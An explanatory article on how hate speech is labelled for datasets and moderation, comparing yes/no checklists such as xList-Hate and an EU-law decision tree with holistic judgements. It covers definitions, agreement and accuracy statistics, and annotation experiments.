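# Yes/No Checklists for Labelling Hate Speech, Compared with Holistic Judgement

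## Two ways to decide whether a text is hate speech

Hate speech commonly means language that attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic they share, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Platforms remove it, researchers count it, and some countries ban it. All of this requires deciding whether a particular text qualifies. Often an annotator, a person who labels texts for a dataset, makes that decision, but increasingly a language model does.

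An annotator can give a text a holistic label by answering one question, "Is this hate speech?" When a model gives the verdict in one step, this is called direct classification. The alternative is a checklist of narrower questions, mostly yes/no, whose answers together decide the verdict.

Two annotators labelling holistically might disagree about an invented post that reads, "Refugees are too lazy to read a bus timetable." One might answer yes because the post insults a whole group of people, while the other might answer no because it is a petty complaint that threatens nobody. Each records only "yes" or "no", so anyone who later opens the dataset can see that they disagreed but not why.

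A checklist asks the same two annotators whether the text targets a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic covered by the definition in use, and whether the content is derogatory. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares ten definitions from international bodies, civil society and platforms, and treats these two conditions as the core of all of them. Almost everyone will call "too lazy" derogatory, but it is harder to decide whether refugees are a protected group. If the verdict requires two yeses, it depends on that decision. The two annotators may still disagree, but a third person can see which question they answered differently.

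### Who needs the labels

Platforms need to label hate speech to enforce their own rules. On large platforms, an automatic classifier typically scores posts and human reviewers look at the worst ones, so the company needs labelled examples to train the classifier and others to test it. Platforms also have to judge the posts that users report. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved in January 2025 from searching for hateful content itself towards acting on reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

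Researchers use labels to measure how much hate speech there is and what happens to it. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 original tweets a day across eight languages. They also found that 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

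Courts and regulators also have to decide whether a text is hate speech under national law. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover for platforms that systematically fail to remove illegal content, including hate speech. A judge has to give reasons for a ruling on a single post, but a researcher estimating how common hate speech is can tolerate some wrong labels, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

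### Two official definitions

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. The definition lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, but the list is left open by the phrase "other identity factor", for which the UN's examples include disability, social origin and sexual orientation, "among many others". The UN notes that this is not a legal definition, that it is broader than the incitement that human rights law prohibits, and that international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

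Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy is narrower and much more detailed. It bans "direct attacks against people" on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. That list is closed, apart from some partial protections. Meta sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 includes comparisons to vermin, allegations of serious crime, and slurs. Tier 2 includes insults to someone's character or intelligence and calls for exclusion. Meta protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from Tier 1 attacks only.

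The UN and Meta definitions therefore lead to different verdicts on the bus timetable post. On a natural reading, it is hate speech under the UN definition because it uses pejorative language about a group defined by who its members are. Under Meta's policy it is a Tier 2 insult, but Tier 2 does not cover refugees, so the post stays up unless a reviewer decides that "refugees" is standing in for an ethnic or religious group. If the post said "Muslims" instead of "refugees", it would break Meta's rule as well.

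Definitions also change. The Facebook policy that Jahan and Oussalah (2021) reproduced in *A Systematic Review of Hate Speech Automatic Detection Using Natural Language Processing* counted statements of inferiority and expressions of dismissal as attacks. Meta's current summary of what it removes mentions neither, so a label that was correct in 2021 may be wrong under the current policy.

People applying the same policy can also reach different verdicts. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on an apparently AI-generated video that showed a Scottish councillor welcoming refugees even if they commit rape. Meta had left the video up because it took the allegation to concern only some refugees. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* explains that a majority of the Board read it as an allegation against refugees as a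 group and ordered its removal, while a minority thought the real target was the politician's supposed opinions. Nobody disputed that the accusation was grave, but they disagreed about who was being accused, which is one of the two questions on the short checklist above.

### Measuring agreement

Inconsistent labels are unfair to users, and they also damage classifiers, which learn from the labels and cannot sensibly be expected to perform better than the people who supplied them. Researchers therefore report how far annotators agree. The simplest figure is the percentage of texts on which two annotators give the same answer, but it flatters them when hate speech is rare. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 texts:

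| | B: hate | B: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hate | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: not hate | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 texts out of 100. Most of that agreement would have happened anyway. If A called 10% of texts hateful at random and B called 12% hateful at random, they would still agree on 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 80.4% of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually fill:

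kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and graded scales as well as categories. All of these coefficients can be low when a category is rare, even if annotators agree on almost every text. When Tonneau and colleagues had annotators mark scam tweets, which are rare like hate speech, raw agreement exceeded 97% but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages.

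*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), a 2016 workshop paper, was an early warning that hate speech labels can be unreliable. The researchers collected German tweets about the refugee crisis by searching for ten hashtags that people used in insulting ways, then filtered them down to 541. Six of the researchers labelled the tweets, two per tweet. Although they knew the literature and its definitions, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only .38. Krippendorff recommends at least .80, or .66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

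They then ran an experiment with 56 participants and 20 tweets. A random 25 of the participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. All participants judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Agreement (alpha) ranged from .18 to .29 across groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Participants who saw the definition did, however, want to ban more of the tweets (32.6%, against 17.6% in the other group). The share of participants who called a given tweet hate speech correlated at .895 between the groups, so the two groups ranked the tweets in much the same way even though individuals within them disagreed.

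That study was small, with 20 tweets and 56 people, but annotators have also disagreed in later, much larger studies. Tonneau and colleagues employed 36 trained annotators, all native or near-native speakers, who applied Twitter's policy using a written codebook. Three annotators labelled each tweet. The researchers hid known positive examples in every batch of 2,500 and sent the batch back if the annotator missed one. Fleiss' kappa for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos with two annotators per clip, has a kappa of 0.416 for a similar three-way choice.

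### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Some of this disagreement comes from leaving the task vague. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one stated rule, whatever they think of it. A sociologist studying how perceptions of hate differ between groups wants the descriptive kind, and a company training a model to enforce its policy wants the prescriptive kind. Low agreement may be the finding in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation it is a sign that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

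In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about meeting the criteria for hate speech, plus detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
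| The same question about criteria, plus a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row fits what Ross and colleagues had found. People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. This suggests that people given the definition were still relying on their own views.

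The annotators in the middle row answered one overall question, so their labels were holistic, and the guidelines alone produced a kappa of 0.78. A study that compares a checklist with unguided holistic labels therefore cannot separate how much of any gain comes from splitting the question and how much from explaining the rule. The 0.78 is probably higher than usual. Tonneau and colleagues also used a prescriptive protocol and got 0.50 on ordinary tweets, where hate is scarce, with three categories to choose from.

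### Measuring accuracy

Researchers score a classifier against gold labels, the labels that a dataset treats as correct. The gold label is usually the majority answer of the annotators, but methods vary. In the Twitter audit, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. *MexHat* settled disagreements by choosing the more severe label, so as to have enough examples in each class.

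If A's answers in the table of 100 texts are the gold labels and B is a classifier, B's precision, the share of texts it called hateful that are hateful, is 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Its recall, the share of hateful texts it found, is 6 out of 10, or 0.60. The F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, is 0.55 for the hateful class and 0.94 for the non-hateful class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, about 0.74, so it gives the small hateful class as much weight as the large non-hateful one. A classifier that never called anything hateful would match B's 90% accuracy on these texts, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

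Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no. AUC is the chance that a random hateful text gets a higher score than a random non-hateful one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. If two hateful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hateful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model can rank texts well even when no threshold separates hateful texts from harmless ones well. In Tonneau and colleagues' study of real tweets, about half of the hateful ones fell within the top 3.2% of scores, yet no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

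### The datasets

Five collections of labelled texts recur in the research on checklists.

- Measuring Hate Speech: 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 annotators rate them on ten items, and combined the ratings into a continuous score. One of the ten, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) lists them, is an overall hate speech question.
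- HateXplain: about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, recorded whether each was hateful, offensive or normal, which community it targeted, and which words led to the decision. Alpha for the labels is 0.42, according to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026).
- HateCheck: a suite of 29 functional tests with hand-written cases, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, designed to expose particular weaknesses in classifiers.
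- Stormfront: posts from a white supremacist forum, with both open and implicit hate.
- The Dynamically Generated dataset: 41,255 entries from four rounds in which trained annotators tried to fool a classifier. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, report an alpha of 0.815 when other annotators checked the original entries of the second round, and 0.55 in the third, when the writers drew on real hateful posts and more of the hate was implicit.

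Scores on such collections do not carry over directly to a live platform. In the Dynamically Generated dataset, 54% of entries are hateful. On a dataset with that mix, a classifier that finds 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have a precision of 0.99. On tweets, at the 0.29% rate of the Twitter audit, its precision would be 0.19, and it would flag about four harmless tweets for every hateful one it flagged.

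### Agreement, accuracy and validity

A set of labels can be judged on whether the labellers agree with one another, whether the labels match the gold label, and whether they capture the concept of hate speech. These are separate questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Kennedy and colleagues point out that several labellers can agree reliably on a biased assessment. If every labeller in a project regards insults to refugees as fair comment, kappa will be high and the dataset will contain their bias.

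Matching the gold label has a similar weakness, because the gold label may be doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed the disagreements and judged 335 of them problematic, including posts labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about an identity group. They reviewed only disagreements, so the result doesn't estimate HateXplain's overall error rate, but it does mean that many of the model's apparent errors may not be errors. *Explain the Flag* (2026) relabelled existing English, French and Greek datasets and found generally low agreement with the original labels. It attributes this partly to differences in scope, since the Greek dataset had been built for offensive speech in general, while the English and French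 ones seemed to use a narrower definition of hate speech than the paper's own.

Capturing the concept, which social scientists call validity, is the hardest to measure because the concept depends on whose definition a project uses. Ten annotators might all label the bus timetable post as hate speech, and a classifier might reproduce that label every time. The label would be right for a project that follows the UN definition but wrong for a team training a model to enforce Meta's current policy, and neither kappa nor macro-F1 would reveal the mistake.

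## Turning a definition into yes/no questions

Most definitions of hate speech pack several conditions into a sentence or two. To turn one into a checklist, the checklist writer first lists its elements and works out how they relate. Some elements are always required, some are alternatives, and some exempt a text. The writer then words each element as a question, adding a scope note (a short explanation of what counts) and examples.

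### A worked example from European law

*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) turns an offence defined in a 2008 EU Framework Decision into yes/no questions. The Decision requires every member state to make it a crime to publicly and intentionally incite hatred or violence against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group.

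Some elements dropped out at once. Every public social media post is public, so a question about publicity would be wasted. The Framework Decision also lets member states limit the offence to conduct that disturbs public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting, but few of them do, and the researchers left this out. That left two requirements, a protected target and a prohibited kind of conduct, and a post can meet each of them in more than one way:

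punishable = (targets a group OR targets an individual as a member of a group) AND the group is defined by a listed characteristic AND (incites hatred OR incites violence)

A post urging people to shoot left-wingers targets a group and incites violence, but political opinion is not on the list, so the answer is no.

Much of the legal detail is in the scope notes. The Framework Decision does not define "inciting" or "hatred", so the researchers borrowed from German case law, under which inciting must show a clear intent to influence others and go beyond contempt or endorsement. Inciting violence includes calls for violent expulsion. "Foreigners" and "refugees", without further detail, are too general to count as a protected group. The post about refugees and bus timetables therefore fails the target question, and probably the conduct question too, since it expresses little more than contempt.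 German law also protects "sections of the population", which includes refugees, so the post would pass the target question under that law.

### The ten questions of xList-Hate

Girón and colleagues wanted a checklist that would work across many datasets and policies, so they compared ten definitions. Five come from the UN, the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, UNESCO, the civil-society group Rights for Peace and the American Library Association. The other five come from Meta, YouTube, X, Reddit and TikTok. In each definition, they looked for wording on five themes: a protected target; derogatory or attacking content; dehumanisation, stereotyping or scapegoating; discrimination or exclusion; and violence, together with context.

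Only the two core conditions, the target and the attacking content, appear in all ten. All five platforms mention dehumanisation or something close to it, but UNESCO is the only one of the other five that does.

Some of this evidence is weak. As evidence of attacking content in X's policy, the comparison quotes only the words "prohibit language". As evidence of a protected target in the Rights for Peace definition, it quotes "incites discrimination, hostility or violence", which names no target. No quoted phrase deals with satire, reporting or quotation, so the question about context rests on Girón and colleagues' own argument that a system without that question would flag people who analyse or condemn hate speech.

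The ten sources are not independent of one another either. For example, UNESCO's quoted wording comes largely from the UN. Borrowing is also common in research. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) found that 17 of 30 research papers had taken their definition from another paper, a law or a platform policy.

The checklist has ten questions in four groups, condensed here:

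| Group | Question | Scope note |
|---|---|---|
| Core conditions | Q1. Does the text target a person or group, openly or implicitly, because of a protected characteristic? | Political belief, occupation and fandom do not count |
| | Q2. Is it derogatory or insulting towards them because of that characteristic? | Mentioning a group without saying anything negative does not count |
| Forms of hateful content | Q3. Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes associated with a group? | "They're all terrorists" is a stereotype |
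| | Q4. Does it dehumanise a group or demonise it as a threat? | This can happen without slurs |
| | Q5. Does it blame a group for society's problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing, purely because of identity? | Includes conspiracy theories |
| Severity | Q6. Does it advocate excluding a group or denying it equal rights? | Covers non-violent calls |
| | Q7. Does it threaten a group or wish harm on it? | Implicit wishes count |
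| | Q8. Does it directly call on others to attack a group imminently? | The speaker is rallying others to act |
| Context and impact | Q9. Does the speaker seem to endorse the hateful message seriously? | Quoting, reporting and joking do not count |
| | Q10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked, threatened or demeaned because of their identity? | Meant to separate broad criticism from attack, and to catch coded hostility |

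A language model receives each question separately, along with the question's scope note and some worked examples, and writes a short justification before answering yes or no. The model is never prompted for a verdict on the whole text, so that it cannot choose a verdict first and fit its answers to match. A decision tree then combines the ten answers.

The worked examples show that the questions check for different things. A sentence explaining that a certain word is a slur contains the slur, which Q3 checks for, but its writer is describing the word rather than endorsing it, which Q9 checks for. A call for a "final solution" to the "problem" of some group contains no slur, but it advocates the group's elimination.

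The examples do not always match the questions. Q2 is about insults based on a protected characteristic, and gamers are not a protected group in the checklist, yet the explanation for an insult to gamers reads "Yes it's derogatory." Q8 is about direct and imminent calls to violence, but the examples of incitement include a remark that glorifies past lynchings. A model that follows the examples will answer slightly different questions from the printed ones.

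### Other ways to divide the concept

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, wrote for the people who draft definitions and guidelines. Their five criteria are decisions to take before any labelling starts:

- which groups can be targets
- whether socially dominant groups count
- whether it matters who is speaking
- how the text has to refer to the group
- what consequences the text might have

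They mark some options as standard, because most definitions and laws include them, and others as optional. Incitement to hatred and to violence are standard consequences, while incitement to discrimination and insults to a group are optional. They are stricter about references to the group, and require the text to contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is therefore not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority, but adding a slur at the end would make it hate speech.

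No standard option covers the speaker, because annotators often see only the text. Where the speaker is known, a project can exempt people who reclaim a slur used against their own group. It can also treat disparaging remarks about female engineers as more serious when they come from a technology company's chief executive than from an ordinary user. None of the 20 English datasets that Khurana and colleagues reviewed includes the speaker as a factor in its definition.

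Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions into 14 elements. Most of the definitions came from research papers, and the rest from platforms, official documents and two chatbots. The four foundational elements are the form of communication, the target, the problematic content and the "addressed attributes", which link the attack to a characteristic that the group shares. Without that link, a remark that some politician is the stupidest in the country is merely offensive. Four more elements spell out the foundational ones, for example by listing the characteristics. The other six, which are accessory, are consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to laws. Only Facebook's definition contains an exception, so anyone writing a checklist will usually have to write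 the exceptions from scratch. Melis and colleagues combined the elements into whole definitions to use as prompts, rather than asking about each element separately.

In *Hate speech operationalization*, Papcunova, Martoncik and colleagues (2021) worked with experts from several disciplines to draw up ten indicators meant to be specific, observable and measurable. In an exploratory analysis of comments about migrants, denial of human rights and promotion of violent behaviour were central to the network of relationships among the indicators. Both closely match xList-Hate's questions about equal rights and violence. These two indicators may not be central in comments about other groups.

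The Rabat threshold test is for criminal cases. Experts adopted it in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012, as part of a plan on incitement to hatred that appears in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). The test has six parts: the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its extent, and the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is. OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022) explains that a statement has to fulfil all six to amount to a criminal offence, so strength on one part, such as a powerful speaker, can't make up for weakness on another, such as a small audience.

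At the top level, the Rabat test is a checklist on which every answer must be yes, but answering the individual questions requires weighing. A court considers how provocative and direct the speech was, how large its audience was, how often the speaker repeated it, and whether there was a "reasonable probability" that it would lead to action against the group. Intent is the closest to a plain yes/no question, because recklessness and negligence are not enough. Context is the hardest to answer with a yes or no, because courts must consider the social and political setting of the time and the test has no rule for which settings count as a yes. Several parts also depend on facts outside the text, such as the speaker's standing and the size of the audience, which an annotator with only a spreadsheet of posts does not have.

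| Decomposition | Starting point | Parts | What each part is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zufall and colleagues | One EU law | 2 requirements, split into 5 labels | A yes/no question, combined by a fixed rule |
| Girón and colleagues | 10 definitions | 10 questions | A yes/no question, combined by a learned tree |
| Khurana and colleagues | Law and social science | 5 criteria | A choice for whoever writes the definition |
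| Melis and colleagues | 20 definitions | 14 elements | A building block for a definition |
| Papcunova and colleagues | Expert discussion | 10 indicators | An observable feature of a comment |
| Rabat test, from OHCHR | International human rights law | 6 parts | A requirement, often a matter of degree |

### Choices that settle a political dispute

Any question about protected targets needs a list of characteristics, and definitions differ on which ones to include. Among the definitions Melis and colleagues collected, the EU's code of conduct for platforms covers race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin. YouTube's adds immigration status, veteran status and being a victim of a major violent event, among others. One research definition includes political opinion, which xList-Hate expressly excludes.

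Melis and colleagues advise against defining hate speech by whether it targets a protected group, because this explains one disputed term with another that varies by culture and law. They prefer to ask whether the attack is motivated by "inherent characteristics" attributed to the group and shared among its members. But "inherent" is also open to dispute. People can change or leave their religion, and refugees can become citizens, so an annotator who takes the word literally might exclude targets that many definitions protect.

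A borrowed list of protected characteristics can also reflect another country's definition of hate speech. Korre and colleagues describe a dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic whose creators used a definition from an American encyclopedia. That definition covers gender and sexual orientation, but the definitions that Korre and colleagues found for Syria, Jordan and Israel do not.

A similar dispute is whether men or white people count as protected targets. Khurana and colleagues let a project leave dominant groups out, treat them like any other target, or count speech against them only under stricter conditions, such as a call for violence. They note that hateful speech can do far more damage to groups without power, which is a reason to treat groups differently. They also note that some laws, such as Dutch law, do not. Of the 20 datasets in their review, four cover only non-dominant groups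 and one, HateXplain, names Caucasians as a possible target. The other 15 do not specify, so anyone who trains a classifier on them cannot tell from the definition whether "men are trash" should have been labelled hate speech.

xList-Hate takes a side on this without announcing it. Its target question lists race and gender with no mention of power, and its worked example for "men are trash" treats the sentence as dehumanising and expects many men to feel attacked. A project that wanted to protect only women would have to rewrite the question and replace the example.

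When a statement concerns religion, it can be hard to tell an attack on a group from an attack on its beliefs. xList-Hate gives a worked example of a statement that disagrees with a religion's teachings, and notes that it is "borderline" on the target question. Khurana and colleagues describe Dutch law as protecting the members of a religion but leaving ample room for attacks on the religion itself. They doubt that this distinction always makes sense, and point to the hashtag #BanIslam, which names only a religion but can clearly harm Muslims.

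Praise for a hateful organisation may not name a victim. Suppose someone posts, "The Klan had the right idea." xList-Hate's target question allows implicit targets, so an annotator who knows what the Ku Klux Klan did can answer yes. Khurana and colleagues require a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and let annotators look for one in surrounding posts only if the task includes them. The post on its own would therefore get a no. It would probably also fail the EU test, which requires incitement, not just endorsement. TikTok's policy, as quoted by Girón and colleagues, refers directly to "violent and hateful organizations". A platform that wants to catch such praise reliably would do better to ask a separate question about organisations than to rely on annotators to infer a victim.

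### How objective are the questions?

Girón and colleagues designed their questions to be as objective and self-contained as possible. But even the first step, listing the elements of a definition, requires judgement. Korre and colleagues asked three annotators who knew hate speech research to mark which components each definition contained. The annotators followed a deliberately literal rule, under which "harmful" counted towards the component "harm" but "hurt" did not. Their average Cohen's kappa was still only 0.64, mostly because individual annotators overlooked components. Melis and colleagues mark "addressed attributes" as missing from Warner and Hirschberg's 2012 definition but present in Vidgen and colleagues' 2021 definition, although both describe "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics" and give the same four examples.

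The EU law project shows most clearly how people answer such questions. In a first study, German prosecutors judged 156 invented posts with no checklist, only their training. The posts were invented because prosecutors would have had to investigate any real post that was punishable. The prosecutors agreed well with one another. Laypeople who received only the text of the German statute agreed very little, while laypeople who used the decision tree agreed more, both with one another and with the prosecutors. Part of that gain may come from the legal interpretation written into the tree, which the statute lacks.

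They then had two laypeople label about 1,000 German posts, using an adapted tree and a manual with explanations and examples. A lawyer labelled 101 of the posts in the same way. Cohen's kappa varied widely between questions:

| | Two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target group | .53 | .52 | .70 |
| Inciting violence | .56 | .64 | .74 |
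| Inciting hatred | .11 | .39 | .00 |
| Punishable | .33 | .43 | .37 |

Calls for violence are fairly easy to recognise. To identify incitement to hatred, annotators must judge whether the writer meant to stir up hostility in others or only to express it. The second layperson and the lawyer agreed on this question no better than chance. The final labels contain only 14 cases of inciting hatred, so a few disagreements could have changed kappa a lot, but the question also covers most of what people ordinarily mean by hate speech.

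Agreement is lower on the verdict than on the target or the conduct as a whole. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation. A simpler explanation is that a punishable post has to meet both requirements, so a disagreement about either one can change the verdict.

Classifiers trained on these labels had similar difficulties, with F1 scores of .72 for inciting violence and .11 for inciting hatred. Combining the separate classifiers through the tree gave an F1 of .42 for punishable posts, compared with .39 for a classifier that predicted the verdict directly. With only 40 punishable posts in the data, that difference is too small to favour either method.

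Large language models also make contestable judgements on narrow questions. In one of several answers that Girón and colleagues publish, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters answered yes to Q3, the slur question, for a comment that women "ain't shit", on the grounds that the phrase is an epithet. Yet in the checklist's own worked example, "trash" in "men are trash" counts as an insult but not as a slur or an epithet. It is hard to see why the two phrases should be treated differently.

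The model also answered yes to Q3 for a comment that called critics of the police "lunatics" and asked whom they would want standing by if armed conservative Muslims attacked their pride parade. The checklist classified this comment as hate speech, but its gold label was not hateful. Girón and colleagues agree with the checklist because they think the comment invokes stereotypes about Muslims and LGBTQ+ people. Another reader could take "lunatics" as ordinary political abuse and the rest as a clumsy argument for having police. For a third comment, a sexual insult to an individual, the model answered that there was no slur, but Girón and colleagues describe it as "involving slurs".

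Q3 covers slurs, epithets and stereotypes together, so a reviewer cannot tell from a yes which of them the model found. Splitting it into three questions would fix that, but it would not settle whether "lunatics" demeans people with mental illness or is just a rude word for opponents.

Very different messages can get the same answer to a yes/no question, even when people answer it consistently. Khurana and colleagues contrast "Throw tomatoes at them!" with "Gun them down!". Both urge violence against a group, so both could get a yes, although only the second threatens anyone's life. The Council of Europe's *Beginners' guide to analysing the content and form of hate speech* has annotators grade a message's violence as low, moderate or high. That would separate the two examples, but annotators could then disagree about two boundaries instead of one.

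## How splitting the task changes the labels people and models give

Supporters of checklists expect annotators who disagree about whether a text is hate speech to agree more on narrower questions. The EU law project raises some doubt about this, because its two laypeople agreed on incitement to hatred hardly more than chance would predict. Testing whether splitting the judgement helps requires one group of people to answer the narrower questions and another to give holistic labels for the same texts, which few researchers have done. Others have varied the labelling instrument (the wording, order, grouping and layout of the questions) and found that labels can shift even when the definition stays the same.

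### Dividing hate speech into parts

In *Factoring Hate Speech* (2023), Ron, Levi and colleagues divided hate speech against Jews into five categories, partly in the hope of making annotation more objective. The categories are contempt in a neutral tone, abuse in emotional language, calls for violence or discrimination, prejudice, and Holocaust denial. A tweet can belong to several categories or none.

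The scheme was tried on 1,050 tweets, but no agreement coefficients were reported and there was no comparison group giving holistic labels. The trial therefore didn't show whether the scheme achieves its aim of greater objectivity. This would also have been hard to measure on the sample, because it contains 181 cases of abuse but only 12 of prejudice, five of contempt and four of Holocaust denial. The categories seldom occurred together (the highest correlation, between abuse and calls for action, was 0.23), so they do record different things, but this isn't evidence that two people would tick the same ones.

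Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, did include a holistic group. They divided 24 people, mostly academics and students, into two groups of 12 balanced by age and gender. Both groups labelled the same 15 comments from Maltese news sites. One group read the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code and decided whether each comment was hate speech. The other answered a series of questions:

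1. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is this because of the person's affiliation to a group? Which group?
3. How does the comment express the attitude: by a derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotype, suggestion or threat? If it makes a suggestion, does it call for violence?

None of these questions mentions hate speech, because the researchers thought people have different thresholds for the term. They inferred each annotator's verdict from the answers, defining hate speech as content that is negative, targets a minority group or its members, and contains a suggestion or a threat.

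| | One overall question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as printed | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as printed | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The two kappa rows look swapped. Randolph's kappa assumes that annotators choosing at random would use every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus one. That gives 0.54 and 0.69, the values in the Fleiss row. If the rows are swapped, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a smaller gain than the rise from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement that the paper describes.

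The sample is also very small, at fifteen comments. If one comment went from a 6–6 split to unanimity, average agreement between pairs of annotators would rise by 3.6 percentage points, so two or three such changes could account for the whole difference.

Each person in the holistic group also had to decide how bad a comment must be to meet the legal definition, whereas the researchers set this threshold for everyone in the checklist group. A fixed rule removes disagreement about the threshold even if people interpret the comments no more consistently than before. That is an advantage of a checklist, but it means we cannot tell from the pilot whether the narrower questions were themselves easier to answer.

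Assimakopoulos and colleagues give no coefficients for individual questions, but they report that annotators agreed more on a comment's attitude and target than on how it expressed that attitude. Participants attributed the lower agreement to inexperience at recognising the devices used to express attitude. Even on the question about attitude, some annotators felt tempted to call a comment negative because its writer disagreed with them.

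A different approach is to keep the question whole and change the form of the answer. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, had crowdworkers label 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims or Roma in three ways:

- a yes/no answer to whether the tweet was hate speech
- a rating from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination)
- best-worst scaling, in which annotators see four tweets at a time and pick the most and least hateful

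The yes/no scheme is a holistic comparison group, but neither of the alternatives, ratings and best-worst scaling, asks about separate conditions. The crowdsourcing platform reported full agreement on about 70% of tweets for yes/no answers, 25% for ratings and 40% for best-worst scaling. Poletto and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. Three people answering at random would all agree 25% of the time with two options, but only 4% of the time with five.

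The ratings captured differences that a yes/no answer hides. About 16% of tweets counted as hate speech in the yes/no task. On the rating scale, half of all tweets were negative but polite, 20% were abusive and under 3% were open incitement. The ratings took about twice as long to collect as the yes/no answers, for almost the same pay. Best-worst scaling took the longest and cost the most.

### One screen or several

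*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) is the largest experiment on task layout with human annotators. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to five layouts. All read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a pool of 3,000. A tweet could be labelled as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

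| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

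The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the rows, even though the tweets and definitions were the same throughout. These percentages do not estimate how common hate speech is on Twitter, because the researchers chose the tweets to cover different levels of disagreement in an earlier dataset.

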